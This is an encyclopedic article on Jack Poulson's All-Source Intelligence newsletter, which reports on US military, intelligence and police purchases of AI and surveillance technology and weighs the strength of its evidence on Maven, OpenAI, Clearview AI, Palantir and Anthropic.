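# Jack Poulson's All-Source Intelligence: a newsletter on defense and surveillance technology companies

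## Who Jack Poulson is and how the newsletter gathers its material

All-Source Intelligence is a newsletter on Substack, written mostly by Jack Poulson, an applied mathematician who used to work at Google. It covers the trade between technology companies and military, intelligence and police agencies, chiefly American ones. It reports who sells facial recognition, phone-location data or artificial intelligence to whom, at what price, and for what use. Poulson started it in the spring of 2023 as All-Source Intelligence Fusion. The name comes from intelligence work, where "all-source" analysis combines many kinds of information, such as satellite images and social media posts. The newsletter relies heavily on the searchable, annotated copies of government contracting records published by Tech Inquiry, a small nonprofit that Poulson also runs.

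### From DARPA to Dragonfly

According to the biography in disruption.institute's *Surveilling the Surveillance Industry*, Poulson finished a doctorate in computational and applied mathematics at the University of Texas at Austin in 2012 and then held assistant professorships at Georgia Tech and Stanford. In those years he did contract work for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on XDATA, an open-source data analysis program. The official who ran XDATA also ran Memex, a DARPA project that built search tools for investigating human trafficking and ISIS. Poulson disclosed this connection in the newsletter's first article, *Mai Tais, More Eyes, and Mercenaries* (2023), because the article was about a Memex contractor.

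He joined Google in May 2016 and worked on recommendation systems and search accuracy. On August 1, 2018, news broke that a group inside the company was secretly building Dragonfly, a search app for China that would remove results the Chinese government objects to. The Intercept (2018) reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it, and Poulson was not among them. But most engineers could read most of the company's source code, and they searched it for details of the project. In an essay for The Intercept (2018), Poulson wrote that they found a blacklist of search terms that included "human rights" and "Nobel prize", code to show air quality data only from an unnamed source in Beijing, and a link between each search and the user's phone number.

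Poulson circulated a resignation letter inside Google on August 20 and left on August 31. Shortly before leaving, he met Jeff Dean, then the company's head of AI. By Poulson's account, Dean argued that Google would censor only a small number of queries, and compared Chinese surveillance to secret US warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In September Poulson wrote to US senators that some employees may have "actively subverted" an internal privacy review of Dragonfly, as The Intercept (2018) reported. Some weeks later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, similarly said in public that the company could leave "well over 99 percent" of queries uncensored.

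Google employees had already protested that year against the company's work on Project Maven, the newsletter's other recurring subject. Maven is a Pentagon program, begun in 2017, that uses machine learning to pick out objects in drone and satellite imagery. The military later used it for targeting. Google began work on it in late 2017. After the protests, the company announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019, according to The Intercept.

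### Tech Inquiry and its funders

Poulson gave the fullest account of what came next in Racket News' *Forget Bellingcat. Meet a Real "Open Source" Watchdog*, a friendly interview from September 2023. In 2019 he attended a closed meeting at Stanford's Hoover Institution, where military and intelligence officials, including a four-star general, asked him why technology workers should have a right to refuse military work. Afterward he began using Freedom of Information requests, which are legal demands for a US agency's records, to seek contracts between defense companies and the Pentagon's new "innovation" offices.

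He was also building a nonprofit, at first to support rank-and-file technology workers who spoke out on human rights. He soured on that work because he thought prominent technology whistleblowers were growing too close to the intelligence agencies, and because even the more radical groups he worked with wanted billionaires to pay for their joint projects. He also concluded from leaked diplomatic cables that at least two small human rights organizations among his partners had secretly passed information to the US embassy in Beijing. Analyzing public records required less money and fewer partners.

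The worst quarrel was over a report on cloud computing. Starting in September 2021, two organizations supported a Tech Inquiry project to map governments' contracts with the big cloud companies: UNI Global Union, a worldwide federation of labor unions, and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is affiliated with Germany's Social Democratic Party. *How Watchdogs are Silenced* (Poulson, 2023) puts the union money at roughly $50,000, the largest sum Tech Inquiry had ever received. In June 2022 the Communications Workers of America, a member union of UNI, reached an agreement with Microsoft that the company would not oppose union drives at the game company Activision. Poulson's report had found that governments paid Microsoft significantly more than Amazon. A UNI official told Tech Inquiry that the federation could not let its name appear on the report, and pointed out that under the contract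 the findings belonged to UNI.

A UNI spokesperson gave another reason, telling The Intercept (2022) that the federation dropped the research because it was no use to the campaign to hold Amazon accountable. The spokesperson added that the official had neither made the decision nor spoken for UNI. UNI and CWA both said that CWA had known nothing of the report. The Intercept, to which Poulson was a contributor, first wrote that CWA had communicated with UNI about it, then corrected this to say that the official had claimed to act on CWA's behalf and with its priorities in mind, but not on its instructions. Poulson often calls UNI an "affiliate" of CWA, which confuses the relationship, because CWA is a member of UNI.

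Both accounts agree that UNI refused to publish, but they differ on why. The official's quoted remarks, which Poulson says he can back with hours of audio recordings, make it hard to believe that Microsoft played no part. One of the remarks, that sticking to Amazon "would have been much simpler", is consistent with both accounts.

Poulson's complaint about the German foundation is less well supported. He told Racket News that its Washington and Israel offices wanted him to cut all discussion of Nimbus, the billion-dollar contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. The Intercept named the foundation as a sponsor but did not report that demand, and for now the only evidence of it is his own account.

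The newsletter followed within months. In the September 2023 interview, Poulson said he had started it about five months earlier. The first article carries an update dated May 12, 2023, so the launch fell between roughly mid-April and that day. Poulson said he wanted an "understated and fact-driven" style, modeled roughly on Reuters wire copy, combined with "more aggressive reporting methodology".

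### From a contract record to an article

Poulson starts with Tech Inquiry's database, which collects contracting records from more than 30 countries, including the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), the European Union and, as far as possible, Israel. He then links the records to military bases and their units, embassies, and the field offices of the FBI and the immigration agencies. Clicking on the US embassy in Kyiv on Tech Inquiry's map, for example, brings up a list of what the embassy has bought. For embassies, the map also shows leaked diplomatic cables.

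Poulson tags many of the relationships by hand, so a wrong match between two companies, or a tie that has since lapsed, will mislead anyone who relies on it later. The underlying records are also incomplete, so failing to find a contract in the database is weak evidence that there is none. Poulson points out that Google's work on Maven never appeared in public procurement data between 2018 and 2021. Many cloud contracts run through intermediaries, so the company whose product the government is buying does not appear as the seller. Agencies can also withdraw records after publishing them, as happened with some of the Maven contracts.

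A typical record lists the parties, the amount and a short description, but doesn't include the contract itself. That is enough detail to write a targeted Freedom of Information request, and Poulson says he files hundreds a year. The records also help him choose which surveillance industry conferences to attend, discreetly "when necessary". He has posed as a customer to hear a contractor's sales pitch for monitoring chatrooms. He also gets some material from leaked documents and whistleblowers. Before publishing, he asks the people and companies concerned for comment.

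That last step can take a long time. In March 2022 Tech Inquiry began asking Amnesty International about its partnership with C4ADS, a Washington research group that gets most of its revenue from the US government. C4ADS's director had called the group a "beta test-bed" for the data company Palantir, whose human rights record Amnesty had criticized. Amnesty answered on the record about a year later. Its spokesperson said that Amnesty had reviewed the matter after learning of the Palantir relationship in March 2022, and that C4ADS's involvement had ended in April 2022. Poulson reads this as a response to his questions, and the dates support that interpretation.

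### Two Six Technologies

The newsletter's first article, a good example of its method, was about Pulse, a platform for sending mass text messages, running surveys and monitoring social media. IST Research originally built the platform. Its founder, Ryan Paterson, had helped run a DARPA project in Afghanistan that gathered information from civilians by text message and radio call-in. In 2021 the investment firm Carlyle merged IST into a new company, Two Six Technologies.

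In July 2020 IST announced a five-year, $66 million contract for "large-scale citizen engagement", beginning with US special operations forces in Africa. A federal commission on AI later cited the deal as an example of countering foreign disinformation. Poulson found in procurement records that the government could spend up to about $316 million under the contract. The records also showed orders from many more customers than the announcement had named, including Joint Special Operations Command, which houses the military's most secretive counterterrorism units. A Freedom of Information request then produced the contract for one customer, the Army's 1st Special Forces Command. It covers a "Tactical Information Warfare Kit" with "disruption capability" and a year of "mobile geolocation data" (the locations of people's phones).

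The contract text is the strongest evidence in the article because it is a primary document, and the words "disruption capability" are hard to read as describing a purely defensive product. Two Six Technologies has since adopted similar language. In *Pulse*, a brochure tied to the 2026 defense authorization act, the company markets the platform as a "cognitive weapon". Neither document shows how soldiers used Pulse, where, or on whom. The gap between $66 million and $316 million is also less dramatic than it looks, because by May 2023 the government had obligated, or committed, $55.4 million, which is below the advertised figure.

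The weakest part of the article is its link to the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, which rests on a chain of associations. One subcontractor on the deal, Creative Radicals, shared three board leaders with Tier 1 Group, a security company that reportedly trained members of the Saudi team that killed him. Poulson put the killing in the subtitle. Todd Huffman, a former IST executive who features in the article, objected strongly when he learned of it. He did not dispute the individual facts, but he rejected the idea that they linked Tier 1's training to Two Six's network. Before publication, Poulson had emailed Huffman at a guessed address and assumed the message was delivered because it did not bounce. Poulson learned the right address only in January 2024, about eight months later, and added a note explaining this. The episode shows that his method can fail when a request for comment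 doesn't arrive or when a headline implies a closer connection than the evidence supports.

Poulson also argued from subcontract records that Maven was always an effort to fuse many sources of surveillance, not just a drone video program. The newsletter's title refers to this fusion of sources. IST had received $1.7 million in 2020 to "examine data and develop algorithms" for Maven, and other subcontracts covered radar imagery, captured enemy material and facial recognition.

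### Trident Spectre

Poulson gathers some material in person rather than from databases. On September 11, 2023, he attended the only unclassified meeting of Trident Spectre 2024, a yearly exercise in which Navy SEAL commandos try out commercial technology. Roughly 350 people from industry and government met in a museum auditorium in Norfolk, Virginia. In *Inside 'Trident Spectre', the yearly tech experimentation program for Navy SEALs*, Poulson (2023) published the names, companies and email addresses of 188 industry attendees. They included staff of Amazon's cloud business, the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and three sellers of phone-location data: Babel Street, Anomaly Six and Outlogic.

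Because he was in the room, Poulson also happened to see a government description of a military use of advertising data. During a demonstration of the contractors' online portal, a staffer scrolled through a call for proposals that mentioned an earlier experiment. The experiment compared location data collected from phone advertising with ships' radio beacons to catch vessels faking their positions.

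The list itself shows only who came to an industry day, and companies come to such days because they hope to sell something. Poulson overstates this evidence when he writes that the presence of an Outlogic executive "appears to confirm" that the company was still contracting with defense and intelligence agencies. He also drops the wire-service style in places. He writes that the exercise's deputy director "lied" in describing SEAL Team Six's cover organization as a testing unit, and he digresses to compare how many foreign bases the United States and China have.

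Poulson published within three days of the meeting, which left the people he named little time to answer. Anomaly Six's co-founder sent a general statement, Clearview's representative said he was not authorized to speak, and a representative of Premise Data declined to comment on the record. Most of the others he named did not respond right away. After the article appeared, an administrator shut down Poulson's account on the portal.

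### Subjects and contributors

The newsletter covers more than military AI. Of the six posts listed as most popular on Poulson's front page in July 2025, three were about the Pentagon and AI, including one on a $142 million Maven contract that had disappeared from the public record. Of the twelve most recent posts at that time, three dealt with the American-backed aid operation in Gaza and its security contractors, and two with new customers for Clearview AI, the Border Patrol and the Army's Green Berets. Three more came from an AI exposition in Washington hosted by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, where antiwar protesters interrupted the speakers.

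Other articles covered the funding of journalism and civil society. One reported that the National Endowment for Democracy, a US-funded body that makes grants to political groups abroad, had stopped disclosing its recipients. Another accused the publisher of OCCRP, a network of reporters who investigate corruption, of suggesting ways for news organizations to obscure sensitive donors.

Poulson shares some of the bylines. The journalist Lee Fang co-wrote the endowment article and an earlier one, from December 2023, on efforts to shape opinion in Israel's favor. Jessica Le Masurier worked with him on a Gaza investigation published in partnership with the broadcaster France 24. By mid-2026, the *All-Source Intelligence* page in the directory Reletter also listed Wyatt Reed and Harrison Berger as authors and counted 143 issues, about four a month, all free to read. The latest issues drew on court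 cases as well as contracts. One covered an e-commerce company's role in a $55 billion program to expand immigrant detention. Two followed a lawsuit between American and British contractors over covert information operations against Iran, where a federal judge had retroactively sealed some of the documents.

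## Military AI contracts and the records that disclose them

A US military contract's legal form largely determines whether the public can see it. Most agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main body of purchasing rules. Its section *4.606 Reporting Data* (2026) requires them to report nearly every purchase above a small threshold to the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), a database run by the General Services Administration (GSA). The records then pass to USASpending.gov, an easier-to-use website that anyone can search without an account. The Defense Department's contracting guidance, *PGI 204.6*, keeps military records out of public view for 90 days after signing to reduce the risk to operations, so the newsletter often describes a contract as "newly public" three months after the military signed it.

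The Pentagon also uses Other Transaction Agreements (OTAs) for much of its AI work. NASA first used these agreements in the 1950s, according to *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). They are exempt from the FAR and from the main law requiring competition for contracts, and the two sides can negotiate almost everything, including who owns the resulting data. OTAs traditionally paid for research and prototypes. In the 2016 defense authorization act, Congress let the Pentagon move a successful prototype into production without a second competition. The department made about 1,700 OTA awards in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, encouraged some uses of OTAs but told the Bulletin that they were also perfect for sweetheart deals.

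FPDS published OTAs, but USASpending.gov mostly does not. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in November 2023 that more than $40 billion in OTAs had never appeared on USASpending.gov, including over $10 billion that appeared to relate to COVID-19. Poulson has written that the site "purposefully excludes" these agreements. By GAO's account, the omission is less deliberate. Congress never put OTAs on the list of awards agencies must report there, and agencies have handled them in different ways. A Senate bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *S. 872* (2025), would add them to the list.

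Even a change in the law would not fix the underlying data. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many OTAs it had or what they were worth. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) still called for better records.

### The deleted Maven contracts

On October 26, 2024, Poulson reported that the government had removed a $142 million Project Maven contract, codenamed "Pavement", from the public record. The contractor was ECS Federal, a technology company that has worked on Maven since 2017. By Poulson's account, Pavement also involved Microsoft and Amazon. A related $52.25 million ECS contract, for gathering open-source and commercially available data on an Army network called SUNet, had disappeared too.

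Tech Inquiry had copied both records before they disappeared, so a reader could look up their identification numbers there and find contracts that the official databases no longer showed. Without a copy, a deleted record normally looks no different from one that never existed. Poulson had also written about them some three years before the deletion, and he presented slides on the same program in *Data Fusion, "Publicly Available Information", and Project Maven* (2022). LittleSis' *Subcontractor Yonder (Formerly New Knowledge)* summarizes Tech Inquiry's findings and names Pavement as one of three ECS contracts for Maven, alongside "Kubera" and "Avalanche". All of this evidence traces back to Poulson, so it is not independent proof, but the Pentagon had a chance to dispute his account and did not.

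The Pentagon answered ten days after Poulson asked for comment. According to *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense cited two provisions of the FAR. The first, 4.606(c), lists eleven kinds of contract action that agencies do not report to FPDS. The fifth item on that list covers actions that some other authority keeps out, for example because reporting them "would compromise national security", and the sixth covers actions whose data would be classified. Both items describe what to leave out of the database, and neither mentions removing a record that has been public for years.

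The second provision, 4.606(d), is a stranger choice because it gives no grounds for deleting anything. Poulson calls it a carve-out for agencies that are not subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), such as the CIA. The provision's text is narrower. Other laws or policies may require such agencies to report to FPDS, and the provision requires them to get approval before they start.

The Pentagon refused to tell Poulson which exempt agency it meant, or whether the national security clauses were relevant. He pointed out that the CIA's chief technology officer had previously held the same job at the Pentagon office that ran Maven, but that is not evidence that the CIA was involved in the contracts. A more mundane possibility, which the official also did not offer, is that the records stopped being public after Maven's targeting work moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence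 Agency in January 2023.

The word "confirms" in the headline is fair if it means that the Pentagon accepted that the records were gone and believed it had a rule to cite. The Pentagon did not confirm who removed them, when, or on what grounds. Poulson's phrase "official legal justification" overstates the reply, since the official named two rules without applying either to the contracts. The original article's summary line, that the government "erased all record" of the contracts, is also an overstatement. The entries disappeared from the public databases, but nothing suggests that the government destroyed its own files. ECS's role was not secret either, since the company advertises its eight years as a prime contractor on Maven.

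GSA has since announced a replacement data feed that will include deleted contracts, according to its *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*. That could make removals easier to spot, although GSA does not say whether the feed will list records withdrawn for national security reasons.

### The closing of FPDS

On the morning of January 27, 2025, three months after the Maven report, Poulson found that he could no longer open FPDS records of OTAs from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which buys AI for the whole department. He thought it was a bug, but two help desk representatives told him on separate calls that the records had been intentionally closed to anonymous users in a new software release. Poulson (2025) reported in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access* that he could see the details again if he signed in through Login.gov, the government's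 identity service. Users had to give their name and address and accept monitoring with "no expectation of privacy".

The restriction lasted about a day. At 9:46 the next morning, Poulson added an update saying anonymous access was working again. GSA had not explained the closure or the reversal.

Poulson has good evidence for the closure, since he tested the site both ways and two staff members gave him the same answer. There is much less evidence for any particular motive. The change came a week after President Trump's inauguration, and Poulson later wrote that the administration had "quickly" begun phasing out anonymous access. But GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) dates the gradual move from FPDS to another website, SAM.gov, to 2020, so the Trump administration carried out the final steps of a migration that was already under way.

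The headline also uses the term "military AI" loosely. The largest agreement in the article is Microsoft's contract to supply the Army with augmented reality goggles, which had a ceiling of $22.3 billion. In March 2026 Poulson went further and described FPDS as the main source for more than $100 billion in "military artificial intelligence contracts". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives about the same figure for all Defense Department OTAs since 2016. Those OTAs include an award to a cosmetics biotechnology company to help develop a manufacturing plant. Unless Poulson was adding up ceilings, the AI share must be well below $100 billion.

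The login requirement came back in February 2026, this time with notice. GSA had opened contract searches on SAM.gov the previous July. On February 9 it announced that the FPDS search page would close on February 24 and that anyone searching SAM.gov would need an account. GSA said the data would "still be available for the general public" without an account on USASpending.gov. This was wrong for many OTAs. GAO again testified to Congress in 2026 that agencies do not consistently report these agreements to USASpending.gov. Anyone looking up a Pentagon AI prototype on government sites now generally had to identify themselves first.

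The technology news site 404 Media had relied on FPDS for many of its investigations into surveillance purchases. Its article *The Government Just Made it Harder to See* reported that the government had "shut it down", and said that the replacement, SAM.gov, made it harder to find out reliably what agencies were buying. Poulson agreed that access had become worse, and added that SAM.gov limited how much data a program could download. But he objected to reports of a complete shutdown, because the old site's backend still responded to automated requests.

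He was right on that point. GSA had announced that the old data feed would run until the summer, and its page on the transition still sent people looking for NASA contracts to the FPDS advanced search. In June 2026 Poulson took a new contract record from the feed. *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov* (2026), an announcement updated on August 11, still scheduled the feed's retirement for later in the fiscal year, which ended on September 30. For most people, though, 404 Media's description was closer to the truth in practice, because those who used the search page could not carry on much as before unless they could write a program to query the feed.

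### OpenAI and Cyber Command

In March 2026 Poulson used these records to report that US Cyber Command, the military command for cyber operations, was paying OpenAI $3.5 million for "AI platform training". In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, he wrote that the only earlier discussion by a person he had found was a LinkedIn post by the procurement analysis company Procure.FYI. A separate copy of the record in a commercial contracts database, HigherGov's *HB00012690001* (2025), matches his account. It lists an OTA that ran from October 16, 2025 to October 15, 2026, followed a competition, and had its full $3.5 million obligated. With the usual 90-day delay, the record would have become public only in mid-January 2026, which may partly explain why so few people had noticed it.

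Poulson called the contract OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. He compared it with the much better-known prototype agreement that OpenAI signed with CDAO in June 2025. The Washington Times called that agreement a $200 million contract but quoted OpenAI's description of it as having "a $200 million ceiling". The Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), and Poulson was still using the $2 million figure nine months later.

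| Agreement | Obligated | Ceiling | Share of ceiling obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO prototype, June 2025 | about $2 million | $200 million | 1% |
| Cyber Command training, October 2025 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | 100% |

The Pentagon had committed 75% more money to the training contract than to the prototype deal, as Poulson wrote, but the most the prototype deal could pay was 57 times larger. His comparison usefully corrects headlines that treated $200 million as money in hand. However, "payout" is the wrong word for either sum, because the Pentagon may not yet have paid what it had obligated. A small first obligation also doesn't show that a deal is unimportant, because the Pentagon can add money as the work proceeds, and access to its networks may be worth more to a company than the first payment.

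Poulson also suggested that the Cyber Command contract conflicted with OpenAI's public assurances. On March 2, while the contract was running, the company announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that OpenAI's services would not go to "intelligence agencies like the NSA". Cyber Command is closely tied to the National Security Agency. Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, previously led both at the same time.

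But Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict the statement as worded. "AI platform training" most naturally means teaching staff to use the software, and nothing in the record suggests that the NSA received it. The assurance also concerned a different agreement, with CDAO, that OpenAI was then revising. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed a March 3 Axios report that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new terms. Poulson's finding does show how little the assurance covered. A reader could easily have taken it to mean that OpenAI was avoiding work with the NSA's closest military partner, which was already a customer.

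In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* disclosed more of the CDAO agreement, based on more than 400 pages that the outlet had obtained through a Freedom of Information lawsuit. The pages cover deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Under all four deals, the companies would brief the Pentagon on where AI was heading and join its staff in simulated crises, and the Pentagon could share information about its missions in return.

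The newly released OpenAI amendment, dated February 27, 2026, provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at "combatant commands", the category to which Cyber Command belongs. OpenAI's main Pentagon agreement therefore expressly allowed work with such commands, which further weakens the idea that the training contract broke a promise. But the amendment predates the statement about intelligence agencies by three days, so it cannot show whether that promise ever became a binding term. The government blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight". OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement bars mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but did not mention the NSA in its reply.

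Two of the documents indicated that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals of military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. This much of the agreement became public only because of a lawsuit, and many of its terms are still secret.

His article also reported two false entries in the databases, each showing a $1 subaward (a payment passed down from a main contractor) to OpenAI. Ronald Lovelace, a security researcher, had added them to expose a weakness and said he had told GSA's inspector general in mid-2025. They were still in the official data in March 2026. Some years earlier, Poulson had found a fake $1 billion subaward from Palantir to itself, which the government later removed.

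The Cyber Command contract is a direct award, so neither case gives reason to doubt it. The cases matter more for articles that rely on subawards, such as Poulson's on Maven's subcontractors. GAO has separately found problems with the completeness and accuracy of subaward data. A subaward that appears only in that data is a lead to check with the companies concerned.

### Clearview AI

Several of the newsletter's contract reports concern much smaller sums. *Green Berets are now using Clearview AI's facial recognition* (June 2025) reported that the Army's 1st Special Forces Command had bought five one-year licenses for $75,000 from Clearview AI, which identifies people by searching billions of photographs copied from the internet. In a notice published that January, the Army had asked for 98% accuracy across 50 billion images.

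Poulson found that this was the command's first direct purchase, but not the Army's. A military police battalion had committed $67,200 to Clearview between 2020 and 2023. US Special Operations Command had committed $46,500 through a reseller, NexTech Solutions. In December 2024, Clearview also received a $150,000 subaward under a $482 million Army intelligence contract held by the weapons manufacturer BAE Systems.

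The article has weaker evidence for why the soldiers wanted the software. Poulson noted that the command also houses psychological operations units, and recalled reports that Ukraine had used Clearview to send Russian mothers pictures of their dead sons. The contract summary does not support a link between the purchase and psychological operations. When the command renewed its licenses the following year, in March 2026, its written justification for limiting competition cited the need to identify "high-value targets", which is a grave military purpose but not psychological warfare.

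Biometric Update's *US Army renews Clearview AI facial recognition contract for special operations* covered the renewal independently. In *CIA-linked private intel firm resold Clearview AI licenses to U.S. Special Forces*, Poulson added the name of the seller, Octaris Technologies, a Virginia company that sells data analysis to the military. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem* credited him with the finding. The Army signed the $78,750 order on March 17, 2026, and the record appeared in the old FPDS feed on June 16, just after the 90-day delay ended. The term "CIA-linked" in Poulson's headline rests mainly on people's past jobs. An investor's pitch listed the CIA among the places where Octaris's founders had worked, and a former senior CIA officer advises one of its business partners. Neither fact shows that the agency has any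 relationship with Octaris.

The military's 90-day delay does not apply to civilian agencies, so Poulson could report two Border Patrol purchases of Clearview a day after the contracts were signed. His article of June 24, 2025 described them as the company's first direct contracts with the Border Patrol, for its Spokane and Yuma sectors. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* later confirmed the orders, worth $30,000 and $15,000, and reported that the Border Patrol's parent agency had since signed a $225,000 contract for Clearview's use in its National Targeting Center and in Border Patrol intelligence units.

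### Palantir and other military AI companies

Palantir appears throughout the newsletter. For one of its first articles, *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (2023), Poulson found a partly redacted notice in which the Pentagon justified buying $13 million of Palantir software without competition. The notice named the product, Maven Smart System, and cited an earlier Palantir contract for Maven worth $91.2 million. The Pentagon said competing systems would have needed "dozens, if not hundreds" of additional data connections, but the redactions make it hard for outsiders to test that claim. By 2026, the military was using the system across the department and had given it long-term funding, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

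The newsletter has published much less on the contracts of three other prominent military AI companies, Anduril, Scale AI and Shield AI, and does not appear to have devoted a contract report to any of them. In the Palantir article, Poulson mentions Scale AI only as a guess at a redacted name, and he labels the guess a hypothesis. He mentions Anduril when questioning the common claim that it and Palantir "took over" Maven from Google. He had earlier traced at least $50 million in Maven work to Amazon and Microsoft, and public records did not show whether either company had stopped that work.

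## Lobbying, investment and hiring between technology companies and government

Besides government purchases, All-Source Intelligence covers the meetings, investments and job changes that precede them, which contract records don't show. For this it uses guest lists, leaked documents, conference remarks and people's career histories. Much of this reporting concerns Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and his think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which wants the US government to adopt AI faster to compete with China.

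Eric Schmidt cofounded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in 2021 and was still its chair and main funder in June 2025, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025). SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal advisory body that Schmidt also led. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued the commission and forced it to disclose records under transparency rules that do not apply to SCSP, because it is private.

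### The leaked workshop packet

On November 29 and 30, 2023, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank with Australian military funding, held a workshop on AI in intelligence analysis, with participants in Washington and Canberra. Poulson's *Leaked details of new collaboration between U.S. and Australian intelligence* revealed the guest list, using a leaked welcome packet, SCSP's *Project on Artificial Intelligence, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Future of Intelligence Analysis*. The organizers had marked the packet "confidential", which was their own label and not a government classification.

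The project's findings came out in September 2024 as the Special Competitive Studies Project's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis*, which lists outside contributors. The table compares the two lists. "Unconfirmed" means the packet has an asterisk beside the name, for "to be confirmed".

| Organization | Packet, November 2023 | Public report, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto, head of geopolitics and security policy | Sellitto, Marina Favaro |
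| OpenAI | Jonathan Reiber, geopolitics and international security (unconfirmed) | Sarah Shoker, Mike Wyatt |
| Groq | Jonathan Ross, chief executive | Ross, Aileen Black, Paul Brown |
| Scale AI | G. Andrew Otterbacher, director of global strategic partnerships | Otterbacher, Heather Horniack |
| Palantir | Geoff Kahn, senior counselor | Kahn |
| CIA | Lakshmi Raman, director of AI; Nand Mulchandani, chief technology officer (unconfirmed in the agenda only); Wayne McCool, associate deputy director for analysis (unconfirmed) | Agency only |
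| US Office of the Director of National Intelligence | John Bieler, director of science and technology; Michaela Mesquite, director of an AI initiative | Agency only |
| Australian Office of National Intelligence | Fergus Hanson, Tom Nicholls, Amita Muthalaly, Patrick Kennedy | Agency only |

Poulson was most interested in a one-hour closed panel on the first day. According to the agenda, Mulchandani would discuss "quick-wins, future opportunities, and obstacles to progress" in AI for intelligence analysis with Sellitto, Reiber, Ross and Otterbacher. An earlier panel was supposed to separate hype from reality, but four of its five speakers worked for companies that sell data or analysis tools, including Palantir.

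Poulson's article mostly matches the packet, and it correctly describes Reiber as unconfirmed. But Poulson counted Mulchandani among the confirmed guests, as the participant list indicates but the agenda does not. He also described the panel as the CIA's technology chief talking to Scale AI and "the three leading LLM companies" (makers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots). That description leaves out two Australian academics, Jie Lu and Zena Assaad, and counts Groq, a chip company, as an LLM company. The bigger problem is that the packet is only a plan, so it cannot show who attended or what they said.

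The public report repeats, almost word for word, the packet's opening scenario about an analyst who uses AI to forecast Russia's next moves in Ukraine, so the leak is almost certainly genuine. It also confirms that Sellitto contributed and that OpenAI took part, but it does not name Reiber. However, the list of contributors also covers a second workshop in February 2024, so OpenAI's people may have attended only that one. The list also does not place anyone on the panel with Mulchandani. The report thanks the CIA and the other agencies without naming their serving officials, so those names are public only because of the leak.

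Poulson complained that a billionaire had run the event "with seemingly no checks on his conflicts of interest". The public report, released long after his article, supports that complaint better than the guest list does. An appendix divides the participants into "technologists", some of whom represented vendors, and "practitioners", who had worked as analysts or alongside them. The technologists were more enthusiastic about AI, while most practitioners wanted guardrails and gradual adoption. The main recommendations lean toward the technologists' views. The report recommends that managers make "reasoned bets" on what AI will do in three to five years, press their agencies for access to the best commercial models, and set up a forum where companies regularly brief intelligence leaders. Companies that stood to gain from this advice helped shape it, and the report is fairly open about that.

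### Anthropic and the CIA

In a March 2026 article on OpenAI's Cyber Command contract, Poulson wrote that Anthropic "has collaborated" with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence "since at least late 2023". He presented the newsletter as the first to reveal this.

The packet does not support a word as strong as "collaborating". It shows one Anthropic policy executive on the guest list for a think tank's workshop that officials from both agencies were also due to attend. The public report adds a second Anthropic employee and a second workshop. This could be called collaborating on a study, but most readers will take the sentence to mean that Anthropic was working with the agencies on intelligence, which neither document shows.

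Better evidence that Anthropic works for American intelligence dates from a year later. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they would offer Claude models to US intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir's platform, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). By February 2026, Anthropic was publicizing this work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, its chief executive wrote that the company had "worked proactively" to deploy its models to the intelligence community, and he listed intelligence analysis among their uses. Poulson was therefore right that Anthropic works for American intelligence, but he based his start date on a workshop.

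The Australian half of the claim is even weaker. The Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on April 1, shortly after Poulson's article, but the memorandum concerns the country's National AI Plan, not its intelligence agencies.

Neither of Poulson's articles includes a comment from Anthropic or mentions asking for one. SCSP had not answered his questions when he published the packet. Amodei's statement comes closest to a company position, but he was addressing a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of Claude.

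The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand*, published in spring 2026, repeated the claim, citing Poulson's packet as showing a "closed-door intelligence collaboration". Poulson also told the magazine he suspected that Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon was partly a marketing strategy aimed at liberals in Silicon Valley. He offered no direct evidence of that motive. But Anthropic was already refusing some government uses of its tools before that fight became public. According to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, the company had angered White House officials the previous September by refusing to let contractors for federal law enforcement use its tools for some tasks, including surveillance of US citizens.

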